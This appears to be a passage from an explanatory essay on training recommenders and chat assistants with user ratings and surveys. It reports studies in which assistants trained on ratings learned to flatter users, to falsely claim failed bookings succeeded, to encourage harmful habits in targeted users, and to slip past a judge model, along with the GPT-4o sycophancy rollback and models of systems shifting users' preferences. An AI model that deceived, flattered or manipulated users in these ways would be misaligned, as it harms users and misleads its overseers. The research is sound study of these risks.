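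These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no margins of error. They also concern interest match, which is further from welfare than the other questions compared earlier. Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video, but the survey asked only whether the video matched the user's interests. A system that learned from the woman's answers might find videos that match her interests better and keep her up even later.

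### Answers as a reward

Platforms used predicted answers before Meta's system. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper describing how YouTube predicted survey responses with a neural network and used the predictions in its ranking. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues made predicted answers part of the reward in reinforcement learning on a large commercial platform that they don't name.

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning recommends items and learns from the rewards that follow, which are usually based on engagement. The REINFORCE algorithm makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, including rewards from later items, which count for less the later they come. The system can therefore learn to recommend an item because of what the user does later. But if the reward includes only engagement, the system learns to recommend whatever leads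 to the most engagement.

Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million survey answers and found that people who had watched or read the same proportion of an item often gave it different ratings. They added a second output to the recommender's neural network to predict whether a user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. Low ratings were scarce, so the researchers gave them three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions of high and low ratings. They also prevented the survey answers from changing the parts of the network that the two outputs shared.

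The model predicted a user's rating as accurately from her history and situation as from the item, its creator and the time she spent on it combined. Using both sets of information worked better than using either alone. This may mean that people's ratings depend a good deal on how generous they are as raters or how their day is going. Accounting for these differences makes the model more accurate overall, but it doesn't help the model choose between two videos for the same person at the same moment.

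The researchers multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted probability of a satisfied rating. If the scores of A and B in the earlier example were engagement rewards, A's new reward would be 50.4 × 0.4 = 20.2 and B's would be 31 × 0.8 = 24.8, so B would rank higher without anyone choosing a weight. In the live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. One likely reason is that most items had fairly high predicted probabilities. With the same engagement, an item at 0.9 gets a reward only 12.5% higher than one at 0.8, so a slightly longer viewing time for the second item can cancel the difference.

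A stricter rule worked better. The researchers set the reward to zero if the predicted probability was 0.75 or lower, and otherwise multiplied as before. A would then earn nothing, even if it held users for an hour. When a platform adds a survey term to a value formula, enough viewing time can always outweigh it, but under this rule viewing time can't make up for missing the threshold. A high predicted probability still can't promote a video that nobody watches, because multiplying it by zero engagement gives zero.

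The researchers applied the rule to just one of the systems that proposed candidates to the platform's final ranker, which probably diluted its effect on what people saw. Over more than a month, five-star answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the survey model hadn't used any of these signals.

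The main measure, engagement that a separate model classified as satisfying, rose by 0.23%, while unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The changes in users' real answers are more reassuring, because a system can learn to raise a predicted score without improving anyone's experience. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiments, so this later paper doesn't provide a second test.

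### Training the ranking model on answers directly

Kuaishou has published two designs for using its questionnaire. In the earlier one, *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the platform first trains a satisfaction model on the available answers, correcting for who responds. The model then estimates how satisfied users were with all the videos they clicked on but didn't answer a question about. The recommender uses these estimates to sort each user's past clicks into levels of satisfaction. It also learns to predict both satisfaction and clicks, treating the estimates as real answers.

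Zhang and colleagues argue that questionnaires have an advantage over likes because people answer them without seeing what others chose, whereas a video's existing likes may attract more. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, their system increased viewing time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback.

Li and colleagues (January 2026) object that designs like this depend on a satisfaction model trained separately and in advance, which adapts slowly to new answers while the rest of the recommender keeps learning from behaviour. They wanted the ranking model to learn from each answer as it arrived, without the much larger volume of behavioural data outweighing the answers.

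To do this, they gave the answers their own small set of parameters within the ranking model, using low-rank adaptation. This technique leaves a large table of numbers in a neural network unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million numbers, but two tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 have only 16,000 in total. Training this small correction with a few answers is easier than retraining the whole network with them.

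The correction feeds into the main model, but behavioural data can't change the correction, and learning to predict the answers can't change the main model. Another part of the training carries users' preferences across. When someone was satisfied with one video and dissatisfied with another, it pushes the main model to rank the first above the second. Li and colleagues adapted this step from direct preference optimisation, a method of training chat assistants on people's choices between two replies. The full training objective has three parts:

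total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

A loss measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The first term penalises the main model for ranking videos differently from what users' behaviour suggests. The second penalises the survey part for misjudging which videos satisfied people, and the third penalises the main model for ranking videos in a way that conflicts with their answers. The two λs weight the second and third terms.

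After training, Kuaishou ranks videos with the main model alone, so the score has no separate survey term. The number λ₂ affects how strongly answers influence the ranking, but unlike a weight of 48.5, it can't be converted into seconds of viewing. To find out whether answers can override engagement, the platform would have to train the model with several values of λ₂ and compare the rankings. The method may use scarce answers more efficiently, but it makes the trade-off between answers and engagement harder for an auditor, or the platform's own managers, to see.

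Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform, on 5.1% of its main traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Viewing time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%. Likes, follows, comments and shares also increased.

Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Meta all report that satisfaction or interest match rose together with engagement. This provides little evidence that users' answers can override engagement, because better predictions of what people like should improve both engagement and satisfaction. The difficult case is when users' answers favour a feed they would use less, and none of the three reports a platform choosing that feed.

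### Do answers help to keep users?

A platform might accept shorter sessions if they made people more likely to come back. Cunningham and colleagues say in their abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention, meaning how many people keep using a platform and how often, but the evidence they give is weaker. Several platforms told them that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. The result depended on the question's wording and how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

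Such a correlation could also have other causes. People who enjoy an app may rate its videos highly and keep using it, even if ranking videos by those ratings wouldn't affect how long they stay. A randomised test can show whether the ranking has an effect, and companies have since published some results.

| Source | What the survey asked | Length of test | Reported effect on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
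| Bakhshi and colleagues | Intention to return | 14 days | Sessions per user up 0.030% |
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the video | 7 days | Seven-day measure up 0.042% and 0.043% |
| Meta | Match with interests | Not stated | Improved, with no figure |

There is now public evidence that a platform can add survey predictions to its ranking without losing users in the first week or two, and may gain a few. The effects are tiny. Li and colleagues report a gain in a retention measure they call "7-day Lifetime". If it counts the days in a week on which someone opens the app, and the average is five, the gain is about two extra days of use per week in total among 1,000 people.

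These results may also overrepresent successes. All three reports come from the companies' own staff, and companies are more likely to write papers about systems they have launched than about experiments in which users left. A platform that tried a much larger weight and lost users would have little reason to publish that result.

Bakhshi and colleagues found that users' answers about whether a video matched their interests didn't significantly help to predict whether they would return the next day. This seems to conflict with Meta's claim, but the finding concerned answers about single videos. A whole feed of better matches could still bring people back slightly more often.

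### What a platform will keep

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a platform can pursue an objective. The company as a whole may aim for more revenue and more daily users. Teams measure their progress over six to twelve months against a group of users who don't receive the new features. To decide whether to launch a feature, such as a ranking change, they typically test it for one to two weeks, measuring outcomes such as clicks and views. The value formula is below all these levels, so people can choose its weights to serve the objectives above it.

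Suppose a team tests three weights on the predicted answer in the example with videos A and B. Sessions per user rise by 0.03% at a weight of 20, don't change at 60, and fall by 0.2% at 100. A team judged on sessions will choose 20, and A still ranks first at that weight. The users' answers have improved the feed in small ways, but they can't reverse the order of A and B, because the team chose the weight by its effect on sessions and not by how much an answer should count as evidence of welfare.

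Zhang and colleagues write that the primary goal of recommendation models is to increase engagement, specifically clicks, and they present questionnaires partly as a way to get more clicks. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, says that ranking by predicted engagement increases long-run retention compared with chronological order, and that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A platform therefore has a commercial reason to start with engagement as its objective, and its teams may also have a reason to avoid changes whose benefits take longer to appear.

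Short tests can reject changes that would have increased use in the long run. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report both cases, which concern quality scores and not surveys. Even so, the results suggest that a change with a delayed benefit could look harmful in a two-week test.

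Running every test for two years isn't practical either. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding the weights that maximise long-term retention would take many large, long experiments, so platforms can try only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but are biased by hidden differences between users.

The measure of success matters as much as the length of the test. In the example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing the cliffhangers from the feed would double the user's utility and reduce her viewing by a quarter, but she would visit just as often. The change would therefore register as a large loss if the platform counted minutes, but not if it counted daily users.

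Counting visits doesn't help someone who would be better off using the app three nights a week instead of seven. If the woman with the nightly hour said this was true of her and the platform acted on it, retention would fall no matter how long the test ran. The platform would act on her answer only if it had some other reason to accept the loss. Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons besides retention that platforms care about quality, including advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and their own ethics. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. That rule covered one kind of content for everyone, so Facebook could adopt it without deciding whether any particular user should spend less time on the site.

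## Can a system learn to get good answers without giving good experiences?

If a platform gave users' answers enough weight to override viewing time, it would solve one problem. But its system would then be scored on those answers, and it could get a better answer from the woman without giving her a better evening.

In the earlier calculation, each answer was the sum of the benefit b, an error c that all the answers shared, and some random error. The system didn't know c, but it couldn't change it either. A system that deals with the user before she answers can change it, because flattery, false information and the moment of asking all affect her reply. If a stands for what the system does, then on average:

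expected answer = b(a) + c(a)

Training on users' answers favours whichever action gets the highest rating. If better videos would raise a user's rating by 0.2, and asking her at a more cheerful moment would raise it by 0.3, the system learns to wait for the cheerful moment. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training makes a behaviour more common whenever good answers tend to follow it.

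Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, use "feedback gaming" to mean getting favourable feedback in ways that don't improve the user's experience, or that harm it. They preferred "gaming" to the older term "tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, such as a change in what they want.

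A system can game feedback by flattering users, hiding its failures, exploiting mistakes in the model that predicts users' answers, or choosing whom and when to ask. Choosing when to ask is the simplest to analyse because it can raise the score without changing anyone's experience.

### Choosing whom and when to ask

Suppose 80% of users say they are satisfied after watching comedy and 30% say so after a long stretch of scrolling. If a platform asks half its questions after each, 55% of the answers are favourable. If it asks 90% of them after comedy, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% are favourable. The score rises by 20 points even though users watch the same things as before.

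A system will learn to get good answers without giving good experiences if it controls when the survey appears and its reward is the average answer. A well-meaning designer could produce the same result with a rule against interrupting people in the middle of a long session. Choosing whom to survey can also raise the average. Surveying new subscribers instead of users who have complained before has the same effect as surveying people after comedy instead of after long scrolling.

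If the platform knows how likely it was to ask after each kind of session, it can undo the distortion with the same inverse weighting that corrects for nonresponse. For example, if both kinds are equally common and users answer all 1,000 questions, 900 of which were asked after comedy, weighting brings the figure back to 55%.

The corrected figure is less precise, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the platform had split the same 1,000 questions equally. If the platform never asks users after long scrolling, no weighting can recover what they would have said.

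Random sampling prevents the system from raising its score by choosing when to ask. Each session has a fixed chance of including a question, and the code that draws the sample is separate from the system being evaluated. The system can still raise its score by moving people from long scrolling to comedy, but that improves their evenings by their own account. The system also shouldn't control the design or position of the prompt, since both affect who replies.

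Random sampling only ensures that the platform asks a fair selection of people. It doesn't correct their answers if the system has misled them.

### When the prediction is wrong

Because a recommender ranks by predicted answers, it can also raise its score by finding videos that the survey prediction model overrates.

Suppose videos with a slow, calm opening get a yes 80% of the time and other videos 50%, because most videos with calm openings are carefully made craft videos. The model learns to predict 80% for a calm opening, and the platform ranks those videos higher. People who make other kinds of video notice and add calm openings to theirs. Once these imitations make up half of all videos with calm openings, the true share of yes answers for videos with calm openings is 65%, but the model still predicts 80%.

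The model was well calibrated when the platform built it, but its predictions became wrong because the platform acted on them. This can happen even if the makers of the videos don't react, since a new ranking can promote old videos with calm openings that the previous ranking had rightly placed low.

The platform can detect the error by asking users new questions about a random sample of the videos the new ranking shows. It then compares the predicted 80% with the observed 65% and retrains the model. A platform that reports only an increase in predicted satisfaction hasn't made this comparison, so the entire increase could come from videos the model overrates.

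### Flattery and hidden failures in simulation

A chat assistant has more ways to influence a user's answer than a video feed does, because it talks to the user who will rate it. Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant would learn if its developer trained it directly on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the cycle. There were four settings:

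| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A view on a contested question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's position |

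The booking setting is the clearest case of a hidden failure. The user couldn't see the assistant's booking attempts and tended to give a bad rating when told of an error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through even when it hadn't. In the therapy setting, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid getting caught.

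These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model almost never showed them outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, since many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore divided the users into a "gameable" group, who would reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit, and a group who wouldn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give them harmful advice while treating the other 98% properly.

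Such a small share is enough if the assistant can tell which users are gameable. Suppose encouraging a harmful habit raises the rating by 3 points with gameable users and lowers it by 3 with everyone else. An assistant that can't tell the groups apart gains from encouraging the habit only if more than half its users are gameable, while one that can tell them apart gains at any share by encouraging only the gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating rises by only 0.06, so a developer watching the average would see almost no change.

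In the main experiment, the assistant had notes on each user, and the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Removing these hints didn't help. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster. When both groups began with identical messages and the assistant could distinguish them only by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A developer therefore can't rely on withholding users' profiles from the assistant to prevent this behavior.

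Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit because the assistant usually knows nothing about them. It can learn only what works on raters in general.

### How far simulated users can take the argument

Language models played the users in these experiments, and their instructions determined what they would reward. The researchers also chose settings where they expected problems. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, a user who tried the harmful activity always had a good experience and tended to rate the assistant more highly afterwards, which Williams and colleagues describe as unrealistic.

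The results therefore can't show how often real assistants mislead people, and the 2% is a setting in a simulation, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The experiments do support the claim that if some users reward harmful behaviour, and something in the conversation identifies them, ordinary training on ratings can teach a system to pick them out. The colours showed that the second condition is easy to meet. Experiments with simulated users can't establish whether enough real people meet the first. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

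*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, points to a growing body of work suggesting that optimising models with simulated users is promising. A model trained that way would learn to exploit the simulated users' weaknesses, including any that real users don't share.

### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up to three-quarters of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so an assistant that still gave harmful advice could look safer than before. Those tests had barely detected the problem even before the safety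 data was added, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant's scores were no different from the original model's.

The second remedy was a judge, another language model that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let much of this through, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool and that concealing an error was deceptive.

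The judge was better at detecting harm in the therapy and politics settings, where it removed most of the bad examples. But the assistant still learned bad behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained, because training now effectively rewarded replies that got both a good rating from the user and the judge's approval. A judge helps most when it can detect every kind of reply that would earn an undeserved good rating, and the booking results suggest that this is hard.

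A developer may not be able to catch the problem by reading the assistant's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues had a trained assistant write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, but a system's statement that it is acting for a user's welfare is still poor evidence that it is.

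### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

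OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this, and it launched the model based on the users' reactions. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

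OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the new training signal, as well as users' preferences between two replies and how much people use the model. If a model has learned to please people in ways that earn a thumbs up, a trial that counts thumbs up will make it look better. The standard evaluations didn't depend on users' ratings, but OpenAI says they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Some of the expert testers had sensed a problem that the other checks missed, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to their doubts.

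This is the best-documented case of user ratings apparently making a widely used assistant worse, but it doesn't isolate the ratings' effect. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings. It describes its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

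### Which conversations people rate highly

After the rollback, it was still unclear whether users' ratings favour harmful conversations in general or did so only in that one release. Anthropic has since examined ratings of its own assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning conversations that could lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For instance, an assistant might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

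Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for false beliefs occurred in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues then applied the same classification to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations:

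| What was distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Real users do reward conversations that an outside classifier rates as risky. That supports the first condition in the simulated experiments, though not conclusively. The middle column records only potential for harm, and some of those conversations may have been as helpful as their ratings suggest. Someone who asks "What should I say to him?" may be right to prefer a finished message to a suggestion that she reflect on her values. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. And according to Anthropic, people who leave ratings may differ from other users and are more likely to rate conversations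 that seem very good or very bad.

The last column needs similar care. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. People who have just expressed regret tend to give low ratings. Those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret, and their ratings stayed high. People can't report a mistake they don't know they've made, even in a survey that samples users fairly.

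The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused any of these conversations. Users often asked for the verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them. Sharma and colleagues did test one part of the training process, a preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer and serves as a reward. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering choices changed little as the sets grew. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, didn't reproduce the tilt in users' ratings, but it did little to filter out disempowering replies either.

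### Ratings after the consequences

The people who regretted sending a message had learned something since they asked for it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training assistants on ratings that people give in hindsight, after they learn the outcome.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying the wrong set is worth −1 to him and buying nothing is worth 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely tells him that one of the sets is 8K, he buys it and leaves happy. If it tells him the truth, he leaves with nothing and may be annoyed. An immediate rating therefore rewards the lie. If the rating is instead collected after he would have had time to use the television, the lie earns −1 and the truth earns 0.

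Making people live with bad purchases to train a chatbot would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome with a language model and show it to the rater. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it isn't based on what the chatbot claimed. Suppose it wrongly shows the television to be 8K in 20% of cases, which would make the purchase worth +1. The lie then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than the truth. Lying would score better than telling the truth only if the simulation were wrong more than half the time.

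The chatbot's statements can't introduce errors into such a simulation, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit errors that are already there. If the simulation always wrongly lists one brand as having 8K, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand. A survey prediction model has the same weakness.

In simulated shopping, training on immediate ratings made satisfaction rise steadily while the real value of customers' decisions fell. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half using each. Each participant received a product requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

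| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have found no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, immediate ratings correlated significantly with the real value of people's decisions for the second chatbot but not for the first. Training on hindsight seems to have made even immediate ratings more informative, because the chatbot had stopped giving people false reasons to be pleased.

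The human results make this stronger evidence than the simulations alone, but a shop is a favourable place to test hindsight. Delayed ratings help when the consequences reach the user and she can recognise them. The shop's customer has one clear requirement and learns within minutes whether the product meets it. A traveller would also discover a false flight booking, at the latest at the airport. The woman with the nightly hour may never get such a clear answer, because she can't know what her month would have been like with more sleep. Anthropic's users with false beliefs are a harder case still, because often nothing had yet happened to correct them.

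### A survey that nobody trains on

Another way to detect gaming is to keep a second survey that is not used for training. The simplest version sets aside a random tenth of the ordinary answers. This would expose a survey prediction model that overrates calm openings. But if the system flatters people, the flattery affects the answers set aside as much as the ones used for training.

A different question, asked later, is more revealing. A platform might train on "Was this video worth your time?" and keep "Looking back over the past week, are you glad of the time you spent here?" out of training. If favourable answers to the first rise from 60% to 70% while those to the second stay at 45%, the system may have learned to raise its score without improving people's weeks. The videos might instead be better but add little to a week, so the platform would still have to investigate. If both rise,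 gaming is less likely, though a user who believes a false claim could answer both favourably.

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues reported a fall in dislikes and dismissals, which came close to this kind of check because their survey model had not used either signal.

A held-out survey loses its value if teams use it to choose features. Suppose a company tries 20 changes that have no real effect, and the survey measures each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to improve satisfaction by about 1.9 points. If the company launches that change and does this every quarter, its staff are optimising for the survey in place of the algorithm. The company can reduce the problem by retesting each winner on a new sample, and by using the held-out survey to block changes rather than to rank them.

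### Users who answer to steer the system

Users can also answer strategically. Someone may skip a video she would enjoy to avoid a week of similar ones, and she may answer "not satisfied" about a video she liked for the same reason. This is a sensible way to control her feed, but it gives the system a false report of her experience.

Other people use feedback to try to change everyone's experience of a model. Williams and colleagues mention users who deliberately reward harmful replies to push a model toward giving more of them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how someone could use feedback to plant information in a model that all its users share, and describes this kind of targeted manipulation as under-explored.

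Random sampling limits how much a campaign can influence the results. If a platform with 100 million users invites 250,000 of them a day to answer a question and gets 5,000 replies, a group of 10,000 campaigners would receive about 25 invitations. Even if they answered every one, they would supply only 0.5% of the day's answers. With a thumbs-down button, all 10,000 could respond whenever they liked.

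Sampling doesn't stop a user from exaggerating to change her own feed. A platform can address this by separating requests for changes from reports of experience. A button marked "show me fewer like this" lets her make the request directly, and a survey that never affects her feed gives her no reason to misreport what she enjoyed. But she has to believe that the survey won't affect her feed, and some people who answer surveys in the hope of a better feed will stop once they know their answers won't change it.

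## Whose answer counts when the system has changed the user?

The customer who bought the wrong television lowered his rating once he learned the truth. Suppose the woman who spends an hour a night on videos says in January that she isn't glad she does, and in July that she is. Nobody has lied to her, the videos are no better, and she sleeps as little as before. After six months of the feed she has stopped minding, and she would still say she was glad even if someone explained exactly how that had happened.

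When a system flatters or deceives a user, she gives an answer she would take back if she knew more. In this case her answer is sincere and well informed, but the system has changed what satisfies her. A change like this in what someone wants or approves of is a preference shift. It can raise a platform's score as much as better videos would. Asking her more questions in July won't show whether the feed should follow her January answer or her July one.

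### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of a system that acts over time, one fixed reward function scores every step. Their model gives a person a separate reward function for each possible state of mind, and the system's actions can change that state. A state of mind here includes anything that affects the person's ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

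Designers then have to decide which state of mind should score each step. The obvious choice is the one the person is in at the time:

total = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Each a is the system's action at one step, each θ is the person's state of mind at that step, and R is the score the person gives. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning in effect maximise the total of these scores. A recommender that learned from a survey question after each video would do the same.

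In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed them and his original self if it did nothing. The original Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100, while the converted Bob scores them at +100. The scores for doing nothing, +10 from the original Bob and −100 from the converted one, come from the figures for a second case with the same mathematical structure, described in an appendix.

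| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, a system that maximises Bob's ratings will convert him. Three steps of conspiracy theories receive a total of +100, but only because the original Bob rates the first step and the converted Bob rates the other two. The original Bob would give all three steps a total of −300.

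A defender of this objective could reply that if the original Bob dreaded his conversion, he should have scored the first step far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale.

The question of scale is more pressing in another of the paper's examples. In one state of mind, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence moves her into a second state, in which she scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 185. The system gains by making her rate more generously, even though she would rather be left alone in either state.

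### Relying on the first answer

If later ratings are suspect, designers could instead ask Bob at the start and use his original scores throughout. This would stop the system from turning the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if he was already one when they asked, the system would keep him one, and if he stopped believing the theories, it would convert him again despite his objections at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Repeating the survey every year might not solve the problem, because the platform would be asking Bob after keeping him a conspiracy theorist.

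Lock-in matters most for people who need to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of when he starts using it. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that relies on someone's first answer may still change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system acting on this ambition persuades him to become one. He then dislikes the life and scores every step of it at −10, but the system keeps him writing because his original self would have approved.

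### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. The table shows what each would do with the original Bob.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Result for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing people into more generous raters |
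| Final reward | Those of the person at the end, for every step | Converts him even if there is only one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those of the person at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he began with |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have given without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him to develop better than he would have on his own |
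| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system mustn't alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Forbids welcome changes too |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Overlooks later harm, and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Requires designers to decide whose view is correct |
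| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind he could reach | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, allows a course of action only if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's two versions agree on nothing, so the system doesn't try to influence him.

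The final-reward objective is a problem for delayed surveys. A question at the end of the year gives the woman time to learn how her evenings have affected her, but a year of the feed may also have changed what she cares about. If a platform trains only on that answer, it gains as much from making her stop minding the lost sleep as from giving her better evenings.

The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Its small, deliberately awkward examples show that none of the objectives works in every case, but they don't show how often a real platform would run into these problems.

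### Changes that people welcome

Bob's missing scores came from an appendix case about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores them at +100 and −100. Bob's scores are the same, but many people who would protect him from conversion would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike, so a rule that protects Bob also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana.

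People can come to value something they first disliked. Someone might hate her first evening of free jazz and love the music a year later. A man with a gambling habit may enjoy betting clips and resent a feed that removes them, then be thankful for the removal once he has recovered. If the system always followed his first ratings, it would keep showing him the clips.

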